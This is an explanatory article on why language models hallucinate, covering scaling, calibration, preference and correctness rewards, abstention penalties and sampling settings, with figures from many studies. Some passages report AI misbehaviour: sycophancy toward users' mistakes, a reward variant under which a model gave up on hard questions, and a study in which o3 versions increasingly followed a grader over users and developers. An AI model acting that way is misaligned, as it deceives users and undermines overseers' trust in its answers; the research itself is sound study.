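Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, which has about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. An automated checker compared each reference's title, authors and other details with online catalogues, and a language model judged whether the reference was relevant. In a comparison with human reviewers, the checker never accepted an invented reference but missed some real ones.

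For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, Smith and colleagues fitted this formula:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula gives these scores for three model sizes.

| Weights | Climate change | School dropout in rural areas |
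|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

In this fit, making a model ten times larger helps as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. But the number of works is only a stand-in for how often a topic appears in the training text, and it also affects how much choice a model has. A model that needs ten references on climate change can pick the ten most famous, whereas ten references on rural school dropout are almost a third of all the works the catalogue lists on that topic.

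Larger models recalled less well-known papers. Among the references that Smith and colleagues could verify, the median paper from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-weight base model. The smallest Llama recalled little beyond a few famous titles, and eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

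These results support the idea that capacity matters, but they don't isolate its effect. Size alone explains 42% of the variation in scores and the number of works explains another 18%, leaving 40% unexplained. Scores for models of the same size differed by as much as 0.23. The collection also mixes base models with post-trained ones, and the prompt's instruction to give a list with no commentary discouraged them from abstaining.

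Making models larger may be an inefficient way to improve their accuracy on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on rare facts rose by about the same amount each time its size doubled. Extending this trend, they estimated that matching people on these questions would take more than 10^18 weights, although their introduction gives 10^15 as an example. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion weights, while their rounded formula gives about 33 trillion. Both estimates go far beyond the models tested and assume that only size changes.

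Training on more web text of the same kind may not help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that facts rare in one were usually rare in the others. Giving a model passages from a search of Wikipedia improved its accuracy, especially on rare facts.

### Facts that appear once

These document counts don't provide a singleton rate for the web. Only about a third of the matching documents contained the answer, so a fact with one match may not appear in the corpus at all. TriviaQA's questions also tend to be about better-known facts, many of which have between 100 and 100,000 matches.

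In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) used scientific data to build training sets with different singleton rates. One task was to propose chemical formulas for materials with specified properties, and the other was to propose changes to DNA sequences that would produce a specified pattern of gene regulation. The test answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and only an exact match counted as a discovery. Training sets with higher singleton rates consistently led to more discoveries in both model families tested.

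This seems to conflict with Kalai and Vempala's theorem linking singletons to hallucination, but they assumed that every unseen statement was equally likely to be true and that nearly all were false. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume that the training text makes some unseen statements, which they call the frontier, much more plausible than others.

Suppose a calibrated model puts 20% of its probability on unseen statements. Half of that goes to frontier statements, of which half are true, and the other half goes to arbitrary statements that are almost all false. The model then makes discoveries 5% of the time and states falsehoods about 15% of the time. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove these limits on the expected share of discoveries:

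α(1 − ρ)(singleton rate − miscalibration − ε₁) ≤ discoveries ≤ β(singleton rate + miscalibration + ε₂)

Each frontier statement has a probability between α and β of being true. The share of the model's unseen probability that falls outside the frontier is ρ. The terms ε₁ and ε₂ are small when the training set is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber truths. As in the original theorem, each limit holds with high probability. The lower limit is zero when ρ is 1, because the model then assigns no probability to frontier statements.

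The singleton rate indicates how much of a calibrated model's output will go beyond its training text. How much of that output is false depends on the subject. Chemistry rules out many formulas, but nothing in a stranger's biography rules out 4 March as a birthday. The researchers chose the singleton rates of the specialised datasets in their experiments, so the results don't show how many facts on the web appear only once.

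### What lower loss has brought

Larger models trained on the same text generally reach a lower loss and answer more factual questions correctly. On TriviaQA questions with more than 100,000 matching documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as one with 560 million weights. Accuracy also rises during training, as it did in Pythia-6.9B. These models were mostly still below the point, described in the Canberra example, where greater accuracy raises the loss.

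A base model's loss is an average over all the text it predicts, so the model can reduce it by learning grammar or programming conventions without learning more facts. In November 2026, OpenAI published loss measurements for its own code, but no measurements of factual accuracy alongside them. Predicting that code well might require extensive knowledge of software, but it would rarely require knowing where Dante was born.

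The record also covers only part of what makes a finished model accurate. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning models. OpenAI notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capabilities without lowering the loss. If OpenAI's models became more truthful in those years, better next-token prediction was probably not the reason.

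OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which also complicates comparisons across that period because it isn't clear whether the published figures correct for the change. Longer tokens each contain more text to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model predicts the text as well as before.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that low loss does not guarantee correct predictions. If a transformer of a common type predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts incorrectly but with very low perplexity. The theorem does not show that users will often encounter such sequences.

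### Separating the objective from the data

Comparisons between released models don't easily show why one is more accurate, because newer models are often both larger and trained on better data. Researchers can study the effect of size more cleanly within a family such as BLOOM, whose models share the same data. Kandpal and colleagues studied the effect of data in a similar way, by deleting documents from the training set. Neither comparison shows what next-token prediction itself contributes, because all the models use it.

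Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, changed the objective and kept the data the same. Cross-entropy training is equivalent to drawing a token from the model and giving a reward of 1/q if it matches the text, where q is the token's probability, and no reward otherwise. Wu and colleagues changed the reward for a match to

(1/q) raised to the power (1 − q)^β

When β is 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy. For a token with probability 0.5, the reward is 2 when β is 0, about 2.3 when β is −0.25, and about 1.6 when β is 0.5. A negative β makes the model's predictions more concentrated.

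Researchers trained models with between 1 billion and 20 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, then trained several of them on another 100 billion. The different objectives led to similar perplexities. But in the second stage, models trained with β = −0.25 consistently scored higher than those trained with ordinary cross-entropy on reasoning tests and on knowledge tests such as TriviaQA.

Models with about the same perplexity and the same training data can differ in accuracy. However, the altered objective doesn't reward truth. On the Canberra corpus, it would give Canberra a probability of about 80.3% instead of 80%, and where most of the text was wrong, it would slightly favour the error. Its advantage must therefore come from how the network learns. Wu and colleagues' comparison can't show whether other objectives would make a larger difference.

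### Common misconceptions

Web pages answer most of the quiz questions above correctly. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) looked for questions that web pages often answer wrongly. Their test has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, and Joshi and colleagues later used it to study Alpaca. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely in the model's training text. Larger models predict that text better, so they should produce more imitative falsehoods.

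The best model, the largest version of GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging it to be truthful, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. In most model families, larger models did worse. In one group of open models similar to GPT-3, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and that you can't see anything if you smash it.

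The scoring counts an answer as truthful if it avoids stating a falsehood, so a model that always said "No comment" would score 100%. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Changing the prompt affected how often GPT-3's answers were truthful but had little effect on how often they were both. The truthful prompt seems to have made GPT-3 more truthful mainly by making it say less.

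Small models may therefore have done well partly because their answers contained less information. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse when Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities models assigned to prewritten true and false answers. No model did significantly better than chance on this version of the test.

The choice of questions is another reason for doubt. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they wrote another 380 using what they had learned. This procedure could make that model look worse than smaller ones, even if misconceptions played no part. But the similar open models, which weren't used to select questions, also became less truthful with size.

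Lin and colleagues also changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. The contrast is good evidence that the questions' length or grammar didn't cause the larger models' failures on the original questions. It fits the prediction that a lower loss makes a model more accurate where most writers are right and less accurate where most are wrong.

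The decline with size doesn't appear to hold for later assistants. Lin and colleagues report that several models released soon after the test scored higher, though still well below humans. These included InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences, and WebGPT, which could search the web. Alpaca also improved after training on true answers. These improvements came from methods other than better imitation of web text, so they don't contradict the original explanation.

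Scores from more recent models are harder to interpret. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so later models may have been trained on them. Outside reviewers also disagreed with about 6–7% of the reference answers, although Lin and colleagues suspect that the reviewers were wrong in some of these cases. Disagreement at that rate matters little when the best score is 58%, but it makes small differences between high scores unreliable.

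### Calibrated and still wrong

Even a model that gives false answers might assign probabilities that show how far to trust them. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues investigated whether language models' confidence in their answers matches how often those answers are correct. This is fairly easy to test with multiple-choice questions, because the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D are its confidence in each answer. Base models are often well calibrated on such questions.

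Open questions are harder to test because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question from a model and grouped those with the same meaning. They treated the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris. They then checked whether the largest group's answer was correct.

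More than 650 calibration tests covered models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. The tests used two sets of general knowledge questions and two sets of mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or a full sentence. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

Base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems before answering. On grade-school problems, the most common of the 50 answers to each problem was almost always correct, but it made up much less than 100% of them. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that calibration could fail here, because their theory requires that a model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, and a model often can't predict its answer until it has done the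 working.

Among base models that answered directly, calibration did not correlate with accuracy. Even models with a billion weights or fewer were well calibrated. A small model can be well calibrated by giving most of its answers low confidence. If a well-calibrated model has 30% confidence in its top answer to each of 1,000 obscure questions, about 700 of those answers will be wrong.

Calibration is also an average over a set of questions, so it can hide confident mistakes. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of its answers to 100 questions. It gets all 80 ordinary trivia questions right and all 20 questions about popular myths wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, even though it is 80% confident in every wrong answer about the myths. TruthfulQA deliberately collects questions of this second kind, so a base model can do badly on it and still be well calibrated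 on general trivia.

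## What changes when training rewards correct or approved answers

Most post-training scores whole responses instead of single tokens. Whether it makes those responses truer depends on what earns a high score.

### Imitating demonstrations

Post-training usually starts with prompts and example responses. For a prompt x and an example response y, the training maximises

log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the response. This is still the next-token objective, so a true answer scores well only if the demonstrator wrote it.

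Even correct demonstrations can encourage hallucination. If a demonstrator looks up an obscure person's birthday and writes it down, training pushes a model that never learned the birthday to state a specific date. Many such examples could teach it to give dates whether or not it has learned them. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new facts reduced hallucination at first and increased it later. Demonstrators could write "I don't know" for facts the model lacks, but they would first have to test the model to find out which facts those are.

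### Approved answers

People can usually compare two responses faster than they can write a good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect such comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses that people prefer. They then adjust the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β·D(π‖π_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score, π_ref is the language model before this stage, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to π_ref. At the maximum of this objective, the probability of each response is its probability under π_ref multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

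Suppose a model starts with 80% on Canberra and 20% on Sydney, β is 0.5, and the reward for Canberra is higher by 1. Training raises the odds of Canberra from 4:1 to about 30:1, a probability of 97%. If the raters wrongly believed that Sydney was the capital and the rewards were reversed, the probability of Canberra would fall to 35%. This objective rewards approval, so it favours true answers only where raters recognise and prefer them.

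Raters often prefer correct answers. Kalai and colleagues note that training on preferences has made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which a rater can look up. A rater who can't easily check an invented birthday may prefer it to "I don't know". If the rater is also the user, a model can also earn approval by agreeing with the user's mistakes, which researchers call sycophancy.

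Written grading instructions can have the same fault. In the WildBench test, language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a response with factual errors. They also cite evidence that language models used as judges sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

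Training on approval also changes a model's confidence. The 97% in the example above depends on the size of the reward and on β, not on how often the model is right about such questions. GPT-4 is the best-known case. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on it as evidence that base models are calibrated. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also cites the report, as evidence that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident.

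Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured this change in four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights by comparing copies saved before and after preference training. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. When Moon rescaled each model's probabilities with a single fitted temperature, most of the difference disappeared. The training seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information about which answers were more likely to be right.

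### Correct answers

For mathematics, programming and questions with known answers, a program can check each response. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so training maximises the probability of being correct. As long as the answer key is right, the reward goes only to true answers. But a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows, and a wrong answer gets the same 0 as "I don't know".

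Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring. An abstention scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. Since some answer would be marked correct and the list of plausible answers is finite, the model must give at least one of them a positive chance of being right, so guessing it has a positive expected score. A guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has an expected score of 1/365 of a point.

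The same argument applies to tests that aren't used directly in training, because developers use test scores to choose data, methods and which models to release. Of the ten influential tests Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models first received the questions with no mention of scoring, and were then told that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure.

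| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without a stated rule, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it made almost four times as many errors. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. The instruction to guess raised GPT-5-mini's right answers by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 56. Only about one in ten of these extra guesses was right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when it could abstain. It had therefore mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong, but ranking models by accuracy penalizes those abstentions.

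This shows that accuracy scores can favour a model that makes more errors. Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different scoring rules and compare them, so we can't tell from this how much of the hallucination in released models comes from such scores.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A simple remedy, which some school exams use, is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. Training with this reward maximises

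P(correct) − L·P(wrong)

If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. To make answering worthwhile only when p is above a threshold t, the penalty L must be t/(1 − t). The expected score is then (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive when p is greater than t.

With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model with 80% confidence should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% confidence, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. The table gives the expected score for answering at other levels of confidence.

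| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Giving 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same incentives, since it only shifts and rescales the scores. Both versions reward true answers and favor abstaining when the model would probably be wrong.

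The rule depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. If a model is 80% sure of a popular myth and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, it should answer, and it will lose 3 points. If the penalty is part of the training reward, losing those points makes the model less likely to repeat the myth, but a penalty stated only in the prompt does not correct the model's mistaken confidence.

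No single threshold suits every use. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. They therefore propose "open rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule alongside each question. A model could then guess when errors are harmless and abstain when they are harmful.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues tested this proposal with four models on SimpleQA in February 2026. They wanted to know whether stated rules would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. In this method, a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. The table gives results without a stated rule.

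| Model | Right: single answer | Right: with agreement check | Right minus wrong: single answer | Right minus wrong: with agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 points | 52 points |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 points | 28 points |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 points | 21 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 points | 14 points |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. But for each model, it removed more wrong answers than right ones.

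When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, all four models scored higher even without the check. GPT-5, for example, went from 5 points to 18. Adding the check improved every score again. It also helped slightly when the prompt stated that there was no penalty, although here Kalai and colleagues changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. So when the prompt states the scoring rules, a developer would have a reason to use the method whatever the penalty.

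The models still answered far too often when errors carried large penalties. They generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below 0 without the check. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored 0.

An increase in abstention doesn't prove that a model is applying the threshold, because a prompt about scoring also mentions that the model may abstain. Moon separated the two effects in the November 2026 study, which used three saved copies of each of the four open models. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered the rate by 5.5 points, whereas a model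 applying the threshold would abstain more often.

Moon also gave the models the probability they needed. Each prompt contained a model's own earlier answer, the chance that it was correct and the scoring rule, and the model had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they answered questions in the usual way, with the "I abstain" line, the higher threshold raised their abstention rates by only about 3 points.

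The models' probabilities contained useful information that their decisions did not reflect. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, took the probability it gave to "yes", and adjusted it using questions with known answers. A separate program released an answer only if the adjusted probability was above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program released 46% of answers, and 71% of those were right. At 0.75, it released 17%, and 82% of those were right. The method depends on adjusting the probabilities with suitable questions. When Moon used ordinary trivia for the adjustment and then tested the models on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, the program did worse at 0.75 than abstaining every time.

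These models are much smaller than the four in the SimpleQA experiment, which did respond somewhat to the threshold. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 mini responded partially to a prompt that offered 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining. The prompt also asked for the model's confidence and listed principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. On PopQA, the share of questions the model answered fell from 97% to 56%, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%.

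Under that scoring, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 70%. A model that followed this rule with accurate confidence would be wrong in fewer than 30% of its answers, so GPT-5 mini still answered too often. Zong and colleagues also ranked the model's answers by its stated confidence and kept the top 56%. Of those, 32% were wrong, so its stated confidence was a slightly better guide to when to answer than its own decisions were.

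### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of choosing one threshold, developers can ask a model to state its confidence and reward it for being accurate. Tan, Lin and colleagues studied rewards of this kind in small models with up to about 4 billion weights. If c is the stated confidence, one of their rewards is

1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer, and −c² for an incorrect one

The squared terms come from the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. If an answer's true chance of being right is p and the model states a confidence of c, the expected reward is 2pc − c². This is highest when c equals p, so the model does best by stating the true chance. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

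The Brier reward equals the average score under the penalty rule above when the threshold t is drawn at random with density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more likely than high ones. For each threshold, the model counts as having answered only if its stated confidence is above t. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this connection.

Small changes to the formula can reward a model for being wrong on purpose. Without the 1 point for correctness, a model can get the maximum reward of 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. When Tan, Lin and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on this reward, its accuracy fell almost to zero. In another version, they kept the 1 point but doubled the squared terms. The best expected reward for a sincere answer is then p(2p − 1), which is negative when p, the chance of being correct, is below one half, so the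 model gets more reward by giving up on hard questions. On a set of reading questions with some of the source texts removed, its accuracy on hard questions was 10%, compared with 21% for a model trained on correctness alone. The gap was smaller on easy questions, at 53% compared with 63%. Near the end of training, some of its responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

The original formula avoided this. On the same questions, the model trained with it was within a percentage point of the accuracy of the model trained only on correctness, and on mathematics problems its stated confidence closely matched how often it was right. The model trained only on correctness was the most overconfident of those compared. Its stated confidence had no effect on its reward, so training did not encourage it to state lower confidence when it was likely to be wrong.

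There is less evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt states. According to Moon's summary, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that a single model trained with varying penalties responded to them only weakly. They also found that separate models, each trained with one penalty, did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. Moon also mentions a case in which reinforcement learning led a model to abstain every time.

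Moon's own attempt used demonstrations instead of rewards. After training one model on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, Moon tested it at 0.3, where it should have answered more often than at 0.5. It answered 17% of questions at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to over 93%. The training had taught the model to abstain in response to particular wordings more than to consider how much an error mattered.

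### Learning what the grader wants

Every reward described so far comes from a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. A model could therefore learn to give correct answers or to give whatever the grader is likely to accept. Both produce the same responses as long as the grader is right.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure whether a model follows its grader or its users and developers when it believes they want different things. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted.

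The experiment suggests that, on factual questions, a model might give true answers in training because it expects a grader to check them, and be less careful about claims it expects nobody to check. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens. It measured whose wishes the models followed, not how accurate they were, and safety training might have changed the result.

### Rewarding facts during pretraining

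Some researchers have rewarded factual text during pretraining itself, while the model is still learning to imitate its corpus. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta did this with a model of 1.4 billion weights in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026). At each step, the model wrote 16 different continuations of a passage, each 128 tokens long. A larger language model compared each continuation with the original text and scored it 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible hallucination and 0 for a definite one. It also scored their general quality. The training then made the best continuation more likely and the worst less likely.

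The model's average score on factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, compared with 44.0 after ordinary next-token training on the same corpus. However, the larger model that acted as judge during training also graded most of these tests, so part of the gain may come from learning that judge's preferences. The two scores based on TruthfulQA avoid this problem because they use prewritten answers. They rose less, from 22.4 to 27.7 and from 35.9 to 42.5, but this is still a clear improvement on questions where imitating the web tends to produce false answers.

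Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that common facts crowd out rare ones. If a corpus contains a thousand statements that brand A's shoes are red and only one that brand B's are blue, a model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. Their method finds wrong answers to which a model assigns high probability and trains it to prefer the correct answer over each of them.

For this they use direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no reward model. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, it maximises

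log σ(β log [π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)])

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. This depends only on how far the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one. A model can improve its score by making the true answer less likely, provided that the false answer falls even further. Used alone, the method reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, from 13% to 10% on PopQA. Combining it with ordinary next-token training on the correct answers raised accuracy to 38%, compared with 30% for the next-token training alone.

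Liu and colleagues trained the model on PopQA's own questions and describe no separate test set. The 38% therefore measures how well the model stored facts it had just been trained on. It is evidence that lowering the probability of likely falsehoods helps a model retain a true answer, but not that the model became more accurate about anything else.

### Error rates of current models

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the independent AI model evaluator Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. The current version, from October 2026, covers business, health, law, science, software and the humanities. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, with 0 meaning as many wrong answers as right ones. The highest scores are 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

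Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong on 22% of questions and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 10%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, and the approximate figures in the second row are calculated from that rate and its net score.

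| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Which model is better depends on the cost of an error. Claude Fable 5.1 knows more of the answers, but when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer about two times in three. Gemini 4 Carbon does so about one time in nine. For a user who considers an error three times as bad as a right answer is good, Fable's responses are worth barely more than a blank page. (The test didn't state that penalty, so Fable might have abstained more if it had.)

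A low hallucination rate alone is little evidence of what a model knows, because a model can reach one by declining almost every question it would get wrong, even if those questions make up most of the test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the current version of the test, at 4%. In the previous version, according to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, with only a billion weights.

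When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models had net scores slightly above 0. On that version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 43. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. A net score can rise because a model knows more or because it abstains more often when it would have been wrong, so the improvement alone doesn't show which kind of training produced it.

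## What temperature and other sampling settings do to accuracy

A model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Its weights determine only the probabilities of possible tokens, and a separate program chooses among them. Without any further training, that program's settings can change how often the answers are true.

### Temperature

To draw a token, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and matches it to the model's probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33, so a number below 0.44 gives "all" and a number between 0.44 and 0.77 gives "the".

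The program can first adjust the probabilities with a temperature, T. If the model gives token w the probability q(w), the adjusted probability is

q_T(w) = q(w)^(1/T) / Σ q(v)^(1/T)

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so odds of 4:1 become 16:1. A temperature of 2 takes square roots, so 4:1 becomes 2:1. The formula has no value at zero, where the program simply takes the most probable token. This is greedy decoding.

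The table gives the chance of drawing the true answer to three questions, if each possible answer is a single token.

| Model's probabilities | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth 0.8, error 0.2 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Truth 0.4, misconception 0.6 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Birthday, 1/365 for each date | 0 or 1 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Low temperature favours the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is true. When a model is guessing a birthday, temperature zero only makes it repeat the same guess. The answer looks more reliable because it never changes, but it still has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

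Low temperature also helps when errors are spread across many wrong answers, as in Krestnikov's experiments with random errors. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each, the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time at temperature 1, 73% at 0.5 and every time at 0.

The best temperature depends on how often the model's favourite answer is right. Suppose a calibrated model chooses between two answers and always gives its favourite a probability of 80%. The favourite is right on 80% of the questions, so greedy decoding scores 80%. At temperature 1 the model sometimes picks the other answer, and accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. But if the questions were about popular myths and the favourite was right on only 20% of them, greedy decoding would score 20% and temperature 1 would score 32%.

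Temperature matters less when the most likely answer already has nearly all the probability, as it often does after post-training. In the earlier example of training on approval, Canberra ended up with a 97% probability at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the program would still draw it 85% of the time.

### Leaving out unlikely tokens

A vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens that make no sense at a given point in a text. Each has a tiny probability, but a long answer gives the program many chances to draw one. If the chance of drawing any of them is 0.1% at each step, a 400-token answer has a 33% chance of including at least one. Higher temperatures make such tokens more likely.

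Truncation methods remove the least probable tokens before the draw and rescale the rest. The three most common ones would treat Jurafsky and Martin's four words ("all" 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15, "that" 0.08) as follows:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, it keeps "all" and "the".
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps "all", "the" and "your", which add up to 0.92.
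- Min-p sampling keeps every token with at least a set fraction of the highest probability. With a fraction of 0.5, the cut-off is 0.22, so it keeps "all" and "the".

Top-k, top-p and min-p sampling remove improbable tokens, which are not necessarily the false ones. If a model asked for the capital of Australia assigns a probability of 0.8 to Canberra and 0.2 to Sydney, Sydney can still be sampled under top-k with k = 40, top-p with p = 0.95 or min-p with a fraction of 0.05, all common settings.

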